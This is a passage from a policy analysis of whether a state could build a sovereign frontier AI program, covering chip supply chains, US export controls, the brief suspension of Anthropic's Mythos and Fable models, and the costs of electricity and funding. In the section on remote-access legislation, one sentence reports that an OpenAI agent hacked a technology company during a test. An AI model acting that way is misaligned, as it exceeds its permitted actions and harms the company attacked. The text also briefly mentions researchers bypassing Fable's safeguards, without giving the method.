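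If the Abu Dhabi campus goes ahead, the Emirates will rise in any count of chips by location. But the Emirati company G42 is due to operate it with several American companies, so much of that compute may be outside the government's control.

### One chip's route through the supply chain

A state that cannot get chips from abroad has to make them, and each stage of production depends on a handful of firms. The table lists the main ones. The time to build a chip factory (a fab) comes from CNAS, and the other times are rough inferences.

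| Stage | Main firms | Countries | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | None if another designer has chips to sell; perhaps two or three years for a new design |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | No alternative supplier; probably many years |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Two to four years for an experienced firm to build a fab, longer for a newcomer |
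| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Several years |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | About three years |

Nvidia designs its Vera Rubin chips in California. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's products supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists two more American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, as leading suppliers of chip design software. A buyer who falls out with Nvidia could in principle turn to Google or AMD, but all three are under US jurisdiction. A state could also hire a team to design its own chip, but it would then have to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC like everyone else.

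TSMC makes the chip's processor in Taiwan by coating a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, with light-sensitive chemicals and printing the circuits onto it with extreme ultraviolet light. The blank wafer and the chemicals may well be Japanese. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned web page whose figures are only a rough guide, gives Japanese firms 55% of the market for wafers (Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are two of the makers) and 70% of the market for light-sensitive coatings. It also lists Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Ajinomoto and Ibiden among Japan's suppliers. A new fab would need replacements for these firms' products too.

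Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a state that lost access to them would have to develop its own before it could equip an advanced fab. Machines already installed would keep working as long as someone could service them, so a lithography ban would mainly stop a country from expanding its chip production. A TSMC embargo would act faster, because it would stop chip deliveries at once.

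TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. New fabs take a long time to build, partly because they need clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's first fab in Arizona already makes 4-nanometre chips, one step behind the 3-nanometre process used for Vera Rubin, and the company plans five more fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment. So even with American support, the most experienced firm in the business is slowly moving only part of its production.

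The chip then needs memory. SK hynix supplies most of Nvidia's memory, followed by Samsung and Micron, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. The number of significant memory producers fell from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones today, according to CNAS, because repeated gluts bankrupted the others. Entry is difficult because a newcomer would spend billions of dollars on a plant that might open just as prices collapsed. A government could absorb such losses, but it would still need years to build the plant and learn the process.

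Finally, TSMC joins the processor and the memory on a single base, using a packaging process called CoWoS that goes into nearly every major AI chip. Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in 2023. By spring 2026 SemiAnalysis considered it "tight but easing", which suggests that packaging capacity can grow faster than other parts of chip production. Shortages can still hold up production, and one reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from 4 million chips to 3 million.

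All of these substitutes would come too late for a state seeking parity. If it started building a fab on the day its deliveries stopped, and the leaders kept growing at even half OpenAI's recent rate, it would be a distant follower before the fab produced anything. It would have to start building years before it left the joint project, or leave with enough chips to last until the fab was producing.

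### Whether money can buy 3 million chips

In principle, the world makes enough chips. Epoch AI finds that available AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies that chipmakers sold about 14 million of their 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 35 million in 2026 and 87 million in 2027. Leicht's 7 to 7.5 million would be about 6% of the total for those two years. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom could fill an order of Leicht's size in less than a year.

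But other customers have already reserved most of the output. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. Since late 2025 TSMC has run its 3-nanometre lines at or above full capacity, delaying maintenance to keep them running. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more. Customers have booked the next generation, at 2 nanometres, through 2028, along with all the capacity of a planned Arizona fab that TSMC hadn't yet started building.

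Many of these claims come from executives who benefit when investors believe that demand is endless. CNAS is also arguing for Washington to keep chips away from China. But rental prices support the claims. The H100 is a 2023 chip and should get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, yet CNAS found that renting one cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand as greater than supply.

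A country can get only so many more chips by offering more money. AI companies used to get extra chips by outbidding smartphone makers for TSMC's production slots, but they now need so many that some production lines have little capacity left. Suppliers have sold much of their capacity under long-term contracts, and CNAS concludes that some of it is unavailable at any price. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less, because it fears building fabs for demand that then disappears. It would have the same reason to be wary of a state that placed one enormous order for a national project.

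A state could try to ease that worry by paying in advance. When sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the production capacity to Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and others had confirmed orders. So designers reassign capacity and favour buyers who are certain to pay. But the state would be bidding against American companies with strong credit. Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is about $70 to 75 billion a year.

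The seller's government has to agree as well. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's richest technology companies, applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Southeast Asia, and the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but the head of SK hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Leicht's price per installed chip could therefore be too low for a buyer without long-term contracts.

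A state that ordered 3 million chips in late 2026 would almost certainly not receive them all by the end of 2027. It might get a few hundred thousand if Nvidia or Google moved it up the queue, but the rest would probably arrive in 2028 or later, by which time the leaders would have expanded further. The United States can avoid the queue because the five large American companies already own about 14 million H100-equivalents, twice what Leicht's project needs. China had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about a quarter of what the project needs.

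The shortage is much less of an obstacle to a fast follower, which by the earlier estimate would need 3 to 4% of OpenAI's research compute. That was about 26,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped that much TPU compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026. Many middle powers could buy it, even at inflated prices, if the American government let them.

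## Checking who can cut off the chips

The American government can stop a state from buying even a follower's supply of chips, because American export law covers almost every advanced AI chip made outside China, including chips that never enter the United States.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled products and the destinations for which a seller needs a licence. BIS can grant or refuse a licence, attach conditions, or leave the application undecided, as it did when ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put chips in Southeast Asia.

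TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and they often go into servers elsewhere in Asia, so a rule that applied only to exports from the United States would miss them. BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad can fall under American export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory with essential American equipment. Every advanced chip factory contains American machines, and chip designers rely on software from Cadence and Synopsys, so even a chip that a French company designed and TSMC made could need an American licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide version of this rule for AI chips when it revised its regulations in November 2026. A covered chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server. A foreign company that ignores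 the rule risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers.

Writing a regulation takes months, but BIS can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Nvidia has received several, including one that stopped its A100 and H100 sales to China in August 2022, weeks before any general rule on AI chips existed. In 2023 BIS extended the requirement to some customers in the Middle East. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use.

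### From Chinese buyers to everyone

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first general rule on chip exports on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The chip controls depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, versions with slower links between chips.

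In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test, which brought those versions under export control. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, and to chips sold anywhere "for an entity" based in China. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In December 2024 BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory and added two more foreign-product rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

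Until January 2025, most American allies could treat the export controls as China's problem. That month the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion framework, which would have made every country's supply of AI chips a matter of American policy. It divided countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Everyone else was capped at about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, though governments that made agreements with Washington could get more, as could approved data-centre companies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in this middle tier, as were Switzerland, Israel and Singapore.

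The cap would have stopped states from matching the frontier and would soon have made it harder for them to follow it. By the earlier estimate, a follower needed 26,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and would need more than 50,000 within a year if the leaders' compute grows even 2.5-fold a year. The framework also required licences for exporting the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

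None of this affected any buyer. In May 2025, days before most of the framework would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The framework is therefore weak evidence of what a future administration would do, but it shows that American officials have already drafted a system for limiting the compute of friendly countries.

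### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which has the same peak processing power as the H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026, under which it would review each licence application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, the exports couldn't reduce supply to American buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips had to pass through the United States, the government could also collect a 25% tariff on them.

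Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips, based on licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026. That is about half of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Alibaba got permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, but Tencent got all 150,000 it had asked for. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military, as Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

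Far fewer chips reached the Chinese mainland. In mid-July the same official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Beijing then let in limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November, and Reuters reported that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of such sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, or only $4,000 for each of those chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the figure is too high.

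On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, and gave no reason. So a government that wants American chips for its national program could be blocked by Washington, by the seller or, in China, by officials who want companies to buy domestic chips.

### The rules in late 2026

BIS released its newest rule on 16 November 2026, to take effect on publication three days later. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide companies based in China, or another country under an American arms embargo, with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS may also respond to countries that tolerate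 evasion by imposing import restrictions or adding companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods.

The rule can also apply to chips after delivery. A data centre in an allied country needs American permission if it later starts renting installed chips to Chinese customers, and data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says operators in allied countries can still buy American chips. A close ally that orders chips for its own laboratory and has no Chinese customers generally needs no licence under these rules.

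Buyers in five other countries now need a licence: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS says there is a high risk that someone in these countries will divert chips to China. A buyer based in the United States is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American company can fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean national laboratory would have to apply for one. This is a serious disadvantage for a solo program, because the chips Singapore can get most easily belong to American owners, who could later deny it access to them.

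In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer powers by extending export law to the remote use of controlled American technology. BIS's new rule reaches remote use only indirectly, by controlling the chips that go to a data centre. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company during a test. That bill concerns models rather than chips.

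### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

The most dramatic use of these powers against allies also concerned models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while only selected security partners could use Mythos. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

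Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and disputes that it justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested the reported technique and found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws.

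Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the risk that a model might reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The government had never used either to require a licence for every foreigner. BIS had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

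Allied governments had no special protection. The European Union gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that several delegations discussed access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick at the G7 summit in France on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos, but they were all American companies and agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but no allied governments.

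Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and a share of the company's computing power. Access for foreign security partners was still under discussion.

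The allies' access depended on a dispute between the administration and one company, which were already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. Joining didn't get them the models. In August, the government still had no public standard for such decisions, and a group of senators asked for one in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

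The episode is weak evidence of what would happen to an ally's chips. Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and could switch them off in an evening, whereas a chip in a French data centre keeps working even if Lutnick writes to Nvidia. The government issued the order because it was worried about hacking, not to target allies or anyone's plans to build a competing model, and it relented within three weeks. The letters Nvidia received are better evidence about chips, and they were all about China except one, which was about the Middle East.

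### An ally orders a million chips

Suppose a G7 government leaves a joint project, announces its own and orders a million Blackwell-class chips, a third of Leicht's number. The installed chips would cost $92 billion to $100 billion at his prices and provide as much computing power as about 2.4 million H100s. The US government could step in at several points.

| What Washington could do | How soon it would take effect | What stands in the way |
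|---|---|---|
| Ask Nvidia, AMD or Google not to sell, or ask a cloud company to end a rental | Days | The company has no legal duty to agree |
| Send the sellers an "is informed" letter | The same day | Grounds written mainly for China and Russia; a lawsuit |
| Add the country to those that need licences | On publication, after weeks or months of drafting | Open conflict with an ally |
| Withhold approval from the state's own chip designer | Before TSMC delivers any chips | The state loses only a program that was years away |
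| Stop software updates, support and spare parts | Months or years | Installed chips keep working |

The first step is the easiest to overlook. An ally's program would depend on rented compute until its own chips arrived, and officials may be able to cut off that compute just by talking to the provider, as with Oracle's lease to Tencent.

A state couldn't avoid American control by designing its own chips. Under the November rule, a factory needs a licence to export certain advanced chips to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised their designer. Established companies in allied countries may already qualify. A new national chip designer would have to check whether it qualifies before it could rely on TSMC.

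Washington would also have plenty of time to stop deliveries, because the order would take years to fill. Suppose 300,000 of the million chips, about 720,000 H100-equivalents, arrive by the end of 2027 and deliveries then stop. If a follower still needs 3 to 4% of OpenAI's research compute, and OpenAI keeps quadrupling its compute every year, those chips would last until about spring 2028. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they would last until mid-2029. At the same two growth rates, the full million would last until early 2029 or autumn 2030. A government that plans to leave would therefore do better to announce its program after the chips arrive, though that is hard with an order this size.

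Nvidia would lobby against a ban, but the sale matters less to it than the price suggests. If chips account for half of the installed cost, the order is worth about $50 billion, compared with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of around $109 billion in the quarter to October 2026. And while chips are scarce, other customers would buy the chips that the ally couldn't. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule would cost Nvidia $44 to 62 billion of data-centre revenue in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that it would cost nothing overall, because of the backlog of orders for newer chips. She had reason to reassure investors, but her claim is consistent with the shortage. Concern about Nvidia's lost sales will restrain Washington more once supply catches up with demand.

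The argument that cutting off chips would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers has had more effect on policy. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used it when he lobbied for the H200 sales, and the head of BIS defended the sales as good for the American "technology ecosystem". But Chinese companies can't yet make enough chips to fill an order of this kind, even if Beijing wanted them to, and an ally seeking parity would get weaker chips. The argument is stronger when the buyer is a follower, which needs fewer chips and can use weaker ones.

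An ally has other ways to retaliate against a refusal, especially if its companies supply chipmaking equipment or materials. Courts might object too, though in June the government acted before the legal questions were settled. These obstacles make a total ban on a G7 member unlikely in ordinary times. Washington would more likely approve the order in stages and attach conditions to each, such as American inspections, limits on what the laboratory may publish, or a promise to keep its models away from certain customers. It has attached conditions to H200 sales and accepted promises from Anthropic. A program that continues on those terms needs another state's consent, so it is not a solo program.

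### Whether controls create the rivals they are meant to prevent

Some analysts think American control of the supply chain leaves other states with no real alternative. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that looks back to the West's Cold War embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, cites Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's description of Washington as a spider at the centre of a global web. But the study also asks whether the controls are as strong as their supporters claim. Anthropic, one of those supporters, argues that shortages of compute are what hold Chinese laboratories back, and that closing the remaining gaps in the controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

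The opposing view is that each new restriction leads more buyers to look for other suppliers. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. It links the growing restrictions to China's drive to replace American technology. After the June directive, CEPA, a research institute on transatlantic relations, called doubts about American reliability "justified". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, used the episode to warn the G7 against depending too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will go further and give different countries different versions of the same model, which would give states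 with the weaker version a lasting reason to build their own.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a good test because Europe built it for much the same reason. The American military owns GPS and deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments worried that Washington might degrade the signal again, or withhold it, in a crisis. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers objecting to Galileo. EU transport ministers approved its funding three months later.

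So the possibility of a cut-off was enough to make allies build a substitute, even though GPS was free and still working. But the substitute, Galileo, took a long time. Private investors dropped out in 2007, taxpayers took over the bill, and the first services began only in December 2016, after roughly €10 billion of public spending. Even then Galileo wasn't fully independent. Europe launched four of its satellites with SpaceX in 2024 because it had lost access to Russian rockets and its own new rocket was late.

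Europe won concessions from the United States over its Galileo navigation system before any of the satellites worked. In 2004 the United States dropped its opposition to Galileo and agreed on a common civilian signal. In return, Europe moved Galileo's protected government signal so that American forces could jam it without jamming their own. The United States negotiated because it believed Europe would finish the system.

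An AI program would be harder to make believable than Galileo was. Europe already made satellites and rockets, and no American company could have stopped Galileo by refusing a single order. It cost about a fiftieth of Leicht's estimate. Navigation technology also changed little while Europe worked, so a satellite accurate to within a few metres was as useful in 2016 as it would have been in 2002. A delay of even three years would leave an AI program behind the frontier. Controls may well push allies into building their own AI, but a project on Galileo's schedule could give them only a fallback for work that doesn't need the newest models.

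## Checking electricity, money and researchers

A state that got its chips would still have to power them, pay for them and find people who knew how to use them.

### Electricity

The project's data centres would use about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) if they ran all year at 6 GW, the top of Leicht's range. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 GW in 2025, so the project would need about a fifth as much.

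The table compares 53 TWh with yearly electricity demand in nine countries. The demand figures are rounded and date from around 2024. They may be off by 10% because countries count grid losses differently. The prices are less exact, since many governments give the largest electricity users a discount.

| Country | Yearly demand, TWh | 53 TWh as a share | Industrial price, US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
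| France | 450 | 12% | 12–15 |
| Britain | 320 | 17% | 25–30 |
| Germany | 500 | 11% | 15–20 |
| Japan | 1,000 | 5% | 15–18 |
| South Korea | 600 | 9% | 12–14 |
| Canada | 600 | 9% | 5–10 |
| Norway | 140 | 38% | 4–8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 170 | 31% | 6–10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 430 | 12% | 5–7 |

The project would add 5 to 12% to national electricity demand in six of the nine states, and about a third in Norway and the Emirates. The price differences in the last column have a modest effect on the total cost. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $530 million a year, so choosing Britain over Saudi Arabia would cost about $10 to 13 billion more a year, which would raise Leicht's figure of $125 billion a year by around a tenth.

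A country can have plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to run these data centres. France exported about 90 TWh more than it imported in 2024, an annual surplus far larger than the project would need. But it was a net importer in 2022, when faults shut down many of its reactors. Norway usually has a surplus too, but it is smaller than 53 TWh and depends on rainfall. Britain and Germany are net importers.

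The chips need firm power, meaning power available every hour of the year. If $275 to 300 billion of chips and buildings last five years, leaving them idle one day in ten wastes about $6 billion a year. A solar farm in Spain produces on average about a fifth of its peak output, so a steady gigawatt would take around five gigawatts of panels, plus storage for nights and cloudy weeks. Cheap solar power can lower the bill, but the grid or a gas plant has to supply the data centre the rest of the time.

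That power also has to reach particular sites. The largest AI sites now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. A site of that size needs its own high-voltage lines and substations, and large new data centres around London, Frankfurt or Amsterdam can wait most of a decade for a connection. Building a power station next to the site can shorten the wait, but manufacturers of large gas turbines have already sold much of their output for the next several years. Nuclear plants take longer to build. The Emirates' four reactors at Barakah, 5.6 GW in total, could supply almost all the power the project needs, but they took twelve years from the first concrete to the last start-up.

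Leicht hopes for a first frontier model within two years, so the first large site would need its power by then. Power can be arranged that quickly. In 2024 xAI (now SpaceXAI) got its first Colossus site running in about four months by moving into an empty factory in Memphis and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Leicht points to Germany, which built a terminal for liquefied gas in ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Both projects depended on somebody powerful deciding that the usual procedures didn't apply. A terminal is also an easier case than a data centre, because it supplies an existing gas network.

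The 6 GW does not all have to be in one place. Most research compute goes to experiments, which a laboratory can spread over several sites. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy experts, says that some training methods can also link data centres in different countries, but that concentrated sites keep a small advantage. So the project could start with one site of about a gigawatt and several smaller ones. Leicht suggests places with spare grid capacity: Scandinavia, Iberia and Australia for renewables, France and Finland for nuclear power, and parts of Germany where heavy industry has closed and left grid connections unused.

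Chatham House thinks that energy gives middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, and that by 2030 it could be the main bottleneck even for the United States. That leverage comes mostly from being able to host other people's chips, which can earn a state good terms but doesn't make it independent.

Electricity hardly limits a follower. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 26,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents that a follower needed then would draw 30 to 40 megawatts. Even if the requirement quadrupled each year, it would not pass about 600 megawatts until the end of 2027, and newer chips would need less. Any country in the table could supply that.

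### The first $500 billion

The next table compares Leicht's $125 billion a year with the size of each economy and its public spending, and the full $500 billion with state investment funds. The figures are rounded and are for about 2025. Public spending covers all levels of government, except in South Korea and Saudi Arabia, where it is the national budget.

| Country | GDP, $ trillion | $125bn as a share of GDP | $125bn as a share of public spending | $500bn as a share of sovereign wealth |
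|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.4 | 4% | 7% | No large fund |
| Britain | 4.0 | 3% | 7% | No large fund |
| Germany | 5.0 | 2.5% | 5% | No large fund |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3% | 7% | No large fund |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 7% | 25% | Over 200% |
| Canada | 2.3 | 5% | 13% | No large fund |
| Norway | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 24% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.6 | 21% | About 100% | About 25% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.3 | 10% | 36% | About 55% |

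Two claims about funding look too strong for the four largest economies in the table. Leicht says no single government could fund the project, and Abecassis and colleagues think sustaining a frontier program would take something like a war economy, with "politically untenable costs". NATO members promised in 2025 to raise core military spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035. A frontier program would cost France, Britain, Germany or Japan about that share of GDP for four years, which is painful but well short of a war economy. Germany has the most room to borrow. France and Britain already run deficits of roughly 4 to 5% of GDP, and bond investors might not tolerate another 3 or 4 points for a project with no customers.

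The small rich states, Norway and the Emirates, couldn't pay out of their budgets, but either could cover the cost by selling about a quarter of its funds. Norway's government can spend only about 3% of its fund a year, around $60 billion, and that money already pays for a large part of public services. To spend more, parliament would have to break a rule that has protected the fund for a generation. The Emirates' funds belong mostly to individual emirates, above all Abu Dhabi. A good part of Saudi Arabia's fund is in domestic projects and companies that it couldn't sell quickly. Japan and Canada have huge public pension funds, but they owe that money to pensioners.

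Governments have committed far less. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large AI computing sites, with up to €10 billion of public money. That would cover less than a month and a half of Leicht's project.

### What the American companies spend

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion in capital spending for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the companies' guidance to put the total at $720 to 740 billion by October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the four would spend Leicht's $500 billion in about seven months.

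Some of this money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud services and advertising systems. It also pays for computers that serve billions of users, which Leicht's project wouldn't have. A fairer comparison is between one company's spending and the project's spending on chips and data centres alone, which is $70 to 75 billion a year. Meta plans to spend the least of the four companies, and its plan for 2026 is $135 to 145 billion, about twice the project's figure.

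The companies can barely afford it either. The four companies' capital spending came to $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

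Investors disagree about how long this spending can go on. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, LaC News24 reports. But in the bank's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). A cut would let a newcomer catch up faster, but the most likely reason for one is that customers aren't paying enough for AI, in which case the newcomer would also struggle to sell its own.

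### Paying for the fifth year

Unlike a treasury, these companies got their $498 billion from customers, who will pay again next year if the products sell. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39% in a year. A government can borrow enough to match the $498 billion for one year, but a frontier program needs funding every year, with no end date.

After Leicht's four years, a state would have about 7 million H100-equivalents. If the hardware lasts five years, the state would have to replace 1.4 million of them a year. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the price of each would fall from $40,000 to about $14,000 by 2030, and the replacements would cost roughly $20 billion a year.

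| Yearly cost after year four, $ billion | Compute stays the same | Compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips and buildings | 20 | 20 |
| Additional chips and buildings | 0 | 98 |
| Staff, at Leicht's rates | 11 | 11 |
| Electricity, at 8 cents | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 35 | 137 |

Doubling compute every year is slower than any leading developer's growth in the last few years, and it still costs more per year than building the project did. The hardware bill would grow by half every year while compute kept doubling, because prices fall more slowly than the fleet grows. The state could choose the first column instead, but it would fall behind the frontier within a year or two.

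Sales to the French public sector wouldn't cover even the smaller bill. If the government paid $1,000 a year for each of France's nearly 6 million public employees to use the national model, the project would earn about $6 billion. If all of the country's nearly 30 million workers subscribed at that price, it would earn about $30 billion, still short of $35 billion. Spending per worker could rise a lot as AI takes on longer jobs, so a captive market might one day support a laboratory. But those workers would have to want the national model even though American companies would be offering models at least as good and, as Brookings points out, Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain.

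A government could push firms to use domestic models by taxing foreign ones or excluding them from public contracts. Leicht expects that his coalition might have to do this. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns that if the domestic model is worse, the policy forces every firm in the country to work with an inferior tool. He compares this to running an economy on wartime infrastructure in peacetime, and thinks a country that tries it will go broke before the war comes.

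Followers have the revenue problem too. Leicht argues that if following costs a steady percentage of what the leader spends, while most of the revenue goes to the leader, a follower loses more money every year. If OpenAI tripled its spending each year, the $0.7 to 1.1 billion needed to follow it in 2026 would become $19 to 30 billion by 2029. OpenAI probably can't triple its spending three more times, but a finance minister who approves $1 billion should still expect larger requests later. The argument is weaker where a follower has a market to itself, such as armed forces or hospitals that can't send their data abroad.

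### What 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers can and can't do

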